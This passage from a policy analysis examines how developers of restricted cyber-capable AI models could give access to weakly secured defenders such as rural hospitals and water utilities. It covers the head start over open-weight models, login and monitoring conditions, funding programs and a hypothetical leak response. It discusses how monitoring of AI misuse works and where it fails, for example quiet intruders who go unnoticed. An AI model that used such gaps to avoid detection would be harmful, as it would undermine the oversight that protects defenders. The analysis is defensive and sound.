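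In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's shortest estimate in June for how long it would take others to match Mythos 5 had been six months. Results on three simulated networks don't establish that the models are equally good at finding new flaws in real software, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that Kimi K3.1 Pro is worse at it.

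Moonshot could have released a model with stronger hacking abilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, while a similar version trained without that precaution scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limit of cyber ability further. China has also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The lag therefore depends partly on what Chinese companies and officials choose to allow, and it could grow or shrink for reasons no American developer controls.

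The best restricted models have also improved. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and users of that model are still ahead of people who download their models, though users of Mythos 5 may not be. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held. A gap of the same length can also mean a larger difference in capability than it used to. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the UK government estimates that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead means 2.8 times the capability, compared with 1.7 times if capabilities doubled every eight months.

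### What a shorter head start changes

A long head start gives a developer time to release a capability to one group of defenders before the others. With 12 months, it could give software suppliers sole access for four months and still leave everyone else eight, enough for four of the eight-week rounds it takes to write and install a patch. With five months, the same plan would leave everyone else one month, which is too short for even one round. A hospital would then have to start monitoring at the same time as its software suppliers start patching, or it would still be preparing when attackers catch up.

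The time left in the head start also affects whether the water utility should get direct access. A later leak does less extra harm because attackers would soon have the capability anyway. Suppose a leak with 12 months left would do $20 million of extra harm, and that this harm, the utility's gain and its chance of a leak all shrink in proportion to the time left.

| Head start left | Gain from access | Added chance of a leak | Harm of a leak | Expected cost | Result |
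|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $400,000 | 6 points | $20 million | $1.2 million | Wait |
| 6 months | $200,000 | 3 points | $10 million | $300,000 | Wait |
| 3 months | $100,000 | 1.5 points | $5 million | $75,000 | Admit |

Halving the time the utility has access before attackers catch up halves the gain but cuts the expected harm to a quarter, so the gain outweighs the harm if access begins after about eight months. Access that begins too late helps little, because a flaw found in the final eight weeks probably won't be patched before attackers catch up. In this example, the utility should get direct access late in the head start, but before those final eight weeks.

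Developers could apply the same idea to each generation of models. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, keeping the restricted one from the hospital protects very few people. By this reasoning, the hospital could now get Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards, while Anthropic reserved the same access to Mythos 5.2 for stronger defenders. A leaked login would still help some criminals, because a hosted model is much easier to use than a downloaded one with around 3 trillion parameters, which needs expensive hardware. But M would be far smaller than in June.

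According to Anthropic, every level of its verification program includes its most capable models, and the levels differ in what users may do with them. This gives the hospital better help with its permitted tasks, but a stolen hospital login would also give access to the newest model. A developer could combine limits on use with rationing by model age by relaxing the limits on older models sooner.

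### Defenders who are still unprepared when it ends

A head start doesn't help a hospital that does nothing to improve its defenses during that time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this danger to the end of China's strict Covid policy. The restrictions kept the virus out for about two years, but when they ended, many vulnerable older people had not been vaccinated, and the available vaccines were less effective than some foreign ones. A wave of deaths followed. Restricting a model can similarly delay attacks while leaving organizations no better protected than before.

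Attacks will also be cheap by then. Each attempt at AISI's 32-step attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. At the lower price, a gang could try 100 hospitals for $4,600. GLM-5.2 did not finish the attack. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, but the rural hospital has none at night either.

*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post on the blog Interconnects, warns against responding with broad limits on open-weight models. It notes that similar fears over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed, and argues that such limits could leave defenders less ready. The earlier false alarms offer little reassurance now that an open-weight model matches Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. The worry about readiness is sounder, because some defenders depend on open-weight models,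 and limits agreed in one country may not bind developers elsewhere.

Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries have capable models, and to invest in faster detection, stronger login controls and automated repairs. This advice suits the hospital whether the head start lasts three months or a year, since those measures stay useful after attackers catch up. Krishnan adds that some systems can't be patched in time and need backups and manual procedures. An attack does less damage if the hospital can register patients on paper and send emergencies elsewhere. A developer can't supply these backups and procedures, but a public agency can pay for them while the developer's restrictions hold.

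### Rich and poor defenders

Baloo argues that restricted access widens the gap between organizations that can defend themselves and those that can't. A large bank without access to a restricted model can hire more analysts instead, but a rural hospital can't. The hospital has the most to gain of all defenders from a tool that does the work of missing staff, if it can use the tool.

The early admissions probably favored well-connected organizations. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A two-person team that also answers the help desk doesn't have time to do that. Since October, Anthropic has offered published criteria and an application form, which are fairer, although well-staffed applicants will still fill in the form better.

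Giving the bank and the hospital the same access wouldn't protect them equally, however, because the bank's security team would fix far more of what the model finds. The hospital also patches late, which leaves it more exposed to other people's leaks. So strict limits on direct access aren't necessarily unfair to the hospital. They become unfair if the developer protects it from those leaks but never sends it any help.

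Krishnan proposed setting aside part of Glasswing's $100 million in credits for CISA or the agencies responsible for each sector to distribute to operators with few resources. Credits alone would do little for operators without the staff to act on findings. The amounts would also be small. If Anthropic had divided $10 million equally among the 156,000 public water systems in the United States, each would have received only $64. A shared service would therefore be a better use of the money.

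A developer also has to decide how to measure losses. The calculation above measures damage in dollars, which favors places where everything costs more. Suppose attacks close two clinics that treat the same number of patients, one in a rich country and one in a poor country where the financial loss is a tenth as large. The calculation values protecting the second clinic a tenth as much as protecting the first. If the developer instead counts patients who go without treatment, the two clinics rank equally, which seems much easier to justify.

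### Countries outside the first group

At the start of June, most of the world's governments and central banks had no access to the strongest cyber models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that they could come to depend on American companies for their security. Anthropic's named launch partners were mainly US technology companies and banks, though the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and Anthropic had offered access to the EU.

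Access has since widened. Anthropic's June expansion covered organizations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the recipients. OpenAI plans to extend access to democratic allies over time. Most poorer countries fall outside both groups, and even foreign organizations that have been admitted can lose access, as the June export controls showed.

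Supporters of putting suppliers first can argue that their patches also reach users in other countries. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows gets the same update as a clinic in Kansas. But the Kenyan clinic's records system may come from a local company that isn't in any early access program, and attackers can still use an AI model to search that system for flaws. An AI developer that wants to protect such clinics would need to give some regional software companies early access, even though each has far fewer users than Microsoft.

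However, an American developer may find it harder to check applicants abroad or hold them responsible for misuse, and some governments might use the flaws they find for spying instead of reporting them. The US National Security Agency did this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, so nationality is a poor guide to who will report a flaw.

Chatham House sees two options for countries that can't build such models themselves. They can align with the United States or China and offer data, energy or favorable treatment in return for access, though this doesn't guarantee access to the newest model during a crisis. Or they can work together by sharing information about threats, setting up cross-border response teams and bargaining with AI companies as a group. Chatham House prefers cooperation. A group could also more easily pay for a shared service that smaller countries could use.

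Open-weight models give excluded countries a third option. A health ministry can run one on its own computers, keep patient data in the country, and continue using the model if an American company or agency changes its policy. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The ministry still needs suitable hardware and people who can fix what the model finds, and attackers can download the same model on the same day. The ministry would get a head start over them only if a developer gave it, or the companies that write its software, access to a restricted model.

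## Conditions, support and response to a leak

A developer that gives the rural hospital direct access, even late in the head start, can attach conditions that make a leak less likely and less harmful. The hospital's two IT staff must carry out most of these conditions, so the best ones take little time and still work when somebody forgets them.

### Before, during and after access

Each person who uses the model needs their own account. With a shared login, nobody can tell from the logs who made a request, and nobody can block one person without blocking everyone who shares it. Each person also needs a hardware login key and a spare, because someone who loses their only key will probably ask to go back to text-message codes.

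A hardware key doesn't stop a thief who copies an open session, so the staff should use the model only on a separate laptop without email or ordinary web browsing. Alternatively, they could use a hosted workspace, a remote desktop that the developer runs with downloads switched off. This keeps findings off the hospital's network, but an intruder on the computer used to connect could still watch the screen. For the riskiest models, the differential access framework suggests secured terminals in controlled buildings, which would be impractical for two staff who also run a help desk.

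The staff should encrypt the findings and set a date for deleting them. If the model finds ten weaknesses a week and the hospital keeps every report, an intruder could learn of 520 weaknesses after a year. Deleting each report after eight weeks would limit that to 80. If a flaw still has no fix by that date, the staff can keep a one-line reminder, such as "appointment server, waiting for the maker", and delete the description of how to attack it.

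All this should take about a week, and the laptop and four keys probably cost less than $1,500.

Once the hospital has access, the developer can limit what the account does. A daily cap on requests would stop a thief from collecting thousands of answers to train another model, but it might not stop them from writing an exploit, which may take only a few requests. Limiting when the account can write exploits may help more. The framework suggests lifting a restriction only for a specific, justified use. If the hospital could write exploits for only two weeks a year, a login stolen at a random moment would have about a 4% chance of letting the thief write them immediately. A patient thief could wait for the two weeks, so the developer should phone the hospital before switching the ability on.

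Logs are useful only if someone acts on them. The two staff members who receive alerts will be asleep at 2 a.m., so the developer's system should suspend a suspicious account automatically and let them restore it in the morning. A false alarm then interrupts testing for only a few hours. But if the same account is also used to monitor the hospital's network overnight, suspending it would turn off the hospital's protection. Monitoring should therefore run under a separate account that accepts only monitoring instructions.

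Access should end on a set date unless the hospital asks to renew it, so that an account busy staff have forgotten about closes instead of staying open. Before renewing, the developer should ask how many of the model's findings the hospital has fixed. If staff have fixed only five of 40 weaknesses, another six months of direct access would mostly lengthen the list of unfixed weaknesses, and a monitoring service would help more.

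### Monitoring and confidential data

The developer wants to read what the hospital sends to the model and what the model returns, because that is the most direct evidence of misuse. The hospital has good reasons to object, since a log from the appointment server may contain patients' names and the clinics they visit, and a question about the firewall may reveal how to get past it. A developer that stored such conversations from thousands of customers would hold a list of weaknesses far more valuable to a thief than any one hospital's.

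Some monitoring doesn't require reading the conversations. Request counts, request times and login records reveal little about patients but would expose a thief who connects from another country at 3 a.m. They probably wouldn't expose a technician who tests a competitor's systems during office hours, or quiet intruders like the Discord group that used Mythos Preview.

The framework lists several techniques that could protect confidential data while letting the developer watch for misuse. Each has limits.

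| Technique | How it could help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it | The developer analyzes usage patterns without seeing the customer's data | It takes much more computing, so it suits simple statistics better than whole conversations |
| Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics | The developer studies trends across many hospitals without identifying one | The noise hides the single odd account the developer is looking for |
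| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it | The hospital proves that every machine it tested is on its registered list | They work only for rules that someone can state exactly, and the list itself may be false |
| Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a processor | A classifier reads conversations that the developer's staff can't see | Somebody still has to read a flagged conversation, and researchers have broken into enclaves before |

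After a leak, the developer needs to know what the thief obtained, but most of these techniques are designed to keep such details hidden. More simply, the developer could store an encrypted record for 90 days, with the hospital and the developer each holding half of the key. Neither could read the record alone, but they could open it together after a suspected theft. The hospital might lose its half, or a dishonest employee might refuse to hand it over, so a third party such as a state cyber agency should keep a copy of the hospital's half.

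The hospital can also send less personal data by testing a copy of the appointment system filled with invented patients and by running software that removes names from logs, although such software will miss some names.

Many customers prefer privacy, so developers competing for them have a reason to offer weaker monitoring. Under the framework, users of higher-risk models would agree to closer monitoring. A hospital that refuses could still use a public model. That seems a fair trade, because monitoring a hospital's questions about its backup settings would do little to benefit the public.

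### Who pays and who does the work

Unlike the login keys, the repairs a weakly secured defender needs are not cheap. Several programs pay for some of these repairs. One program mainly supplies AI models, and the others mostly supply ordinary security help or develop new tools.

| Program | Who it serves | What it provides | Size and length | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
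| Anthropic's state and local program | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Credits for public AI models, plus training | Up to $15 million | First group under way; California and Texas have joined |
| Project Watershed 250 | Texas water utilities | Free assessments, AI tools and help with repairs | Six months from August 31 | Still running |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Rural hospitals in South Carolina | Free security services, backup devices, replacement of old equipment | Six months from October 26 | Still running; includes a hospital in Newberry |
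| UPGRADE | Hospitals, through the teams that build its tools | New tools for finding and patching flaws | More than $40 million | Teams are building tools and test copies of hospitals |
| Water Watch Center, from DEF CON Franklin | Water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Free intrusion detection and advice | Depends partly on grants | Help for utilities in 26 states |

Anthropic's program does not supply its restricted models. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the credits are for publicly available models and that the program is separate from Glasswing, although the headline of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) suggests that the credits are for Mythos. The credits cover Anthropic's code-scanning product, which has since begun running on Mythos 5 for some customers, so a few participants may now get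 findings from a restricted model.

Smaller governments can each apply for up to $100,000. The full amount would buy 13 of the $7,500 penetration tests imagined earlier, far more than the county IT office could act on. Anthropic's experts give weekly training and support, but the county's own staff have to do the repairs. At the program's launch, Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. That result predates the program, and StateScoop doesn't report how many of the vulnerabilities the state fixed. The program launched as states were losing federal money, including a grant program for state and local cybersecurity.

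Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to open-source developers, more than twice the amount for state and local governments, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Hospitals benefit from the fund when they install the patches those developers produce. Infrastructure operators that want a restricted model must apply through other routes, such as Anthropic's October infrastructure program or OpenAI's $1 billion commitment.

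The Texas pilot, Project Watershed 250, relies on donated services. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 participating companies. They provide AI tools, simulated attacks and expertise, according to *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026). Several of the companies, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Tenable, also work with Anthropic's restricted models, so a utility might benefit from such a model without holding an account.

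Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) promises "hands-on remediation support", meaning help fixing the problems the assessment finds. This may help a utility with one part-time IT worker more than any number of credits would. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the announcement doesn't estimate how many the pilot will reach.

Project Lifeline 250 applies the same idea to rural hospitals. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes physical backup devices that would let a hospital keep providing critical care after an attack, and replacements for high-risk and outdated equipment. The participating companies include Cisco, Microsoft and Zscaler. Another company, Rilian, is connecting the security tools through software that uses AI agents, according to *White House backs cyber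 pilot to shield rural hospitals* (Salivio, 2026). The best-known participating hospital so far is in Newberry, and it will get the companies' services for free (*Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, Greenville Business Magazine, 2026).

*South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the pilot will also evaluate technologies for use across the country. But the White House cyber office hasn't said what happens to either state's participants after six months, so a hospital that comes to rely on free monitoring could lose it in April. Starks notes that the office has so far announced partnerships only with Republican-led states.

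South Carolina at least has an organization that might take over, its Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity program (SC CIC). The program began with a team of four that took on a monitoring project for just over 30 organizations. Grants alone paid for that project until state funding began in February 2020.

The Water Watch Center is a joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts. It pays security companies to serve utilities that could not hire them. Geller (2026) reported in August, in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, that utilities small enough to qualify make up more than 90% of the country's 50,000 community water systems, which supply homes year-round.

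*Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the center was helping utilities in 26 states by November. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted it in its first 15 weeks. But 100 systems are only about 0.2% of those eligible, and a system that contacts the center has not necessarily received protection. At that pace, the center would need well over a century to hear from every eligible system. New programs often speed up, but DEF CON Franklin is seeking philanthropic grants to pay for this one, and its founder has said that the federal government ultimately needs to step in.

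ARPA-H's UPGRADE works on a longer timescale because it develops new tools with equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them. To address the shortage of people, they repeat a proposal for a national service program, modeled on AmeriCorps, that would train engineers and send them to under-resourced defenders. They would also ask banks, pension funds and other investors to contribute, since those investors stand to lose money if widely used software or infrastructure fails.

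### Improving security first

Some developers may prefer to refuse the hospital now and invite it to apply again once its security is better. In the earlier figures, early access was worth $50,000 a year to the hospital and added three percentage points to the chance of a leak. If a leak would do $5 million of extra harm, the added risk costs $150,000 a year, so the developer should refuse. If the hospital cuts its own chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, the added risk falls to 0.6 points and costs $30,000 a year, so access is worth more than it costs.

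Improving security first also helps the hospital even if it never gets the model. Texas Cyber Command has been tracking attackers who disrupted water systems in several states through controllers reachable from the internet. A utility can take a controller off the internet without AI.

How long the improvement takes depends on what the developer asks for.

| Improvement | Rough time for a small organization | Sensible condition for access? |
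|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys, named accounts, a separate laptop | One week | Yes |
| Closing old accounts and listing all machines | One to two months | Old accounts yes; the full list can follow |
| Keeping and reviewing logs | One to three months | Yes, though a provider can do it |
| Separating the plant's network from the office | Six months to two years | Only for tests that touch the plant |
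| Replacing old controllers or scanners | Years | No |
| Hiring and training security staff | Often years | No |

These times are estimates, though Ee and Kraprayoon also warn that training skilled staff could take years. The newest open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks about five months after its release. A hospital that had to finish a six-month pilot before applying for a restricted model could find that attackers already had something similar. Asking defenders to make every improvement first amounts to refusing them access, but the one-week improvements use up very little of their head start.

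If the hospital's chance of a serious breach is 20% a year, it runs roughly a 10% risk while it spends six months improving its security. Most of that risk would remain even with a restricted model, which by the earlier estimate would save the hospital only $25,000 in that time. Monitoring and backups matter much more during the wait, so a developer that delays access should help the hospital find a provider for them.

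The hospital can also use a public model to prepare. It could compare the staff list with the login list to find accounts nobody uses, explain a confusing firewall rule, or draft an inventory from the hospital's purchase records.

### A leak at the water utility

Suppose the regional water utility is in Texas and has direct access to a restricted model. At 2 a.m., the developer's system detects that the account of one of the utility's two security analysts is being used to ask about a controller the utility doesn't own. The requests come from an unfamiliar address. The system suspends the account.

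Within the first hour, the developer cancels every access key the utility holds and ends all its open sessions, including the other analyst's. It restores each account once it confirms that the account is safe. CISA needed more than 48 hours to cancel many of its exposed credentials. A delay that long would give this thief two more nights of access.

At 3 a.m., the developer phones the utility's named contact instead of emailing, because the intruder may be reading the utility's mail. The contact confirms that the analyst is asleep. The utility disconnects the analyst's laptop from the network but leaves it running, since switching it off would erase evidence in its memory. The plant's operators turn off remote access to the pumps and work from the control room.

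By 8 a.m., the developer and the utility are working out what the thief took. The developer's logs show that the thief copied a session nine days ago and made 14 requests. The utility's logs show that someone opened a folder of 60 findings on the second day. If either set were missing, they would have to assume that the thief had everything the account could produce or the folder contained.

Forty-five of the 60 findings are weaknesses in the utility's own settings, including the shared password at the plant. Staff start with the ones an outsider can reach from the internet, and change the plant's password before lunch. The other 15 are flaws in products from four manufacturers.

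By Tuesday evening, the utility and the developer have warned all four manufacturers. Each needs to know which flaws the thief has, when the theft happened, and whether the folder contained a working exploit. The manufacturers already knew about 11 of the flaws but had treated them as routine, and the theft is a reason to fix them first.

Somebody also has to warn the other utilities that use the same products. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the federal government typically coordinates between large technology suppliers and utilities, but had spent a year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would lead that work. In this example, Texas Cyber Command could send the warning instead. It is responsible for incident response in the state, and issued an advisory after the attacks on exposed controllers. It would still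 need partners to reach utilities outside Texas.

After a theft, there is less reason to hold back a warning until the patch is ready, because at least one attacker already has the details. The first warning can tell utilities to disconnect a product's remote access without describing the flaw. A manufacturer can add detection rules for customers whose security software can use them, as FireEye did after attackers stole its tools.

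Over the next two weeks, the developer can use its own restricted model to help the manufacturers draft and test patches. A patch usually takes 14 days to write and 43 to install, so customers are exposed for 57 days. Writing it in three days would reduce that to 46 days, but installing it in ten would reduce it to 24, even if writing still took 14. Most of the emergency effort should therefore go to helping other utilities install the patches or disconnect the affected products.

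A month later, the developer has to decide whether to readmit the utility. It should find out how the thief got the session, whether the utility has fixed the cause, and how the staff behaved once they knew about the theft. If the analyst had opened an email attachment on the laptop reserved for the model, the developer could readmit the utility but require a hosted workspace, or offer output-only access. If the analyst had lent the login to a contractor, the developer would have more reason to refuse direct access.

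The developer may not be neutral, because it earns money from customers and may also want to blame one of them for an embarrassing leak. The differential access framework suggests that an independent body could handle admissions when a developer has a conflict of interest, and the same body could decide on readmission.

### Penalties and reporting

In this example the developer noticed the theft. But often the recipient will be the first to suspect something, perhaps because a laptop behaves strangely, and will have to decide whether to tell anyone.

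Suppose access is worth $400,000 a year to the utility, and the developer imposes a one-year ban on any recipient that reports a leak. The utility thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will discover the leak on its own. Reporting costs the utility $400,000, so staying silent is cheaper unless the penalty for hiding a leak exceeds about $1.3 million ($400,000 ÷ 0.3). A public utility would pass a fine that large on to its customers. If a prompt report brings only a one-month suspension, reporting costs about $33,000, and a penalty of roughly $110,000 for hiding the leak is enough to make silence more expensive.

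Heavy penalties for leaks would probably discourage reporting, especially where detection is poor. A developer could promise that anyone who reports a suspected leak within 24 hours will face no more than a short suspension, unless they caused it deliberately, and that it will not penalize false alarms. It could reserve long bans for recipients that hide a leak or repeatedly ignore the conditions.

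A leak exposes the utility's own pumps to attack, which already gives it a strong reason to be careful, though leniency might make some recipients careless. A larger problem is that the decision may fall to the analyst who opened the attachment, who is probably thinking about their job, not the utility's $400,000. The developer's promise will do little good if the utility fires people for honest mistakes.

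Developers have similar reasons to keep quiet about their own leaks, since they can lose customers over them. A fair agreement would also require the developer to tell recipients within 24 hours if someone may have stolen the recipients' findings from its systems, so that a recipient such as a utility can change its passwords before the thief uses them.
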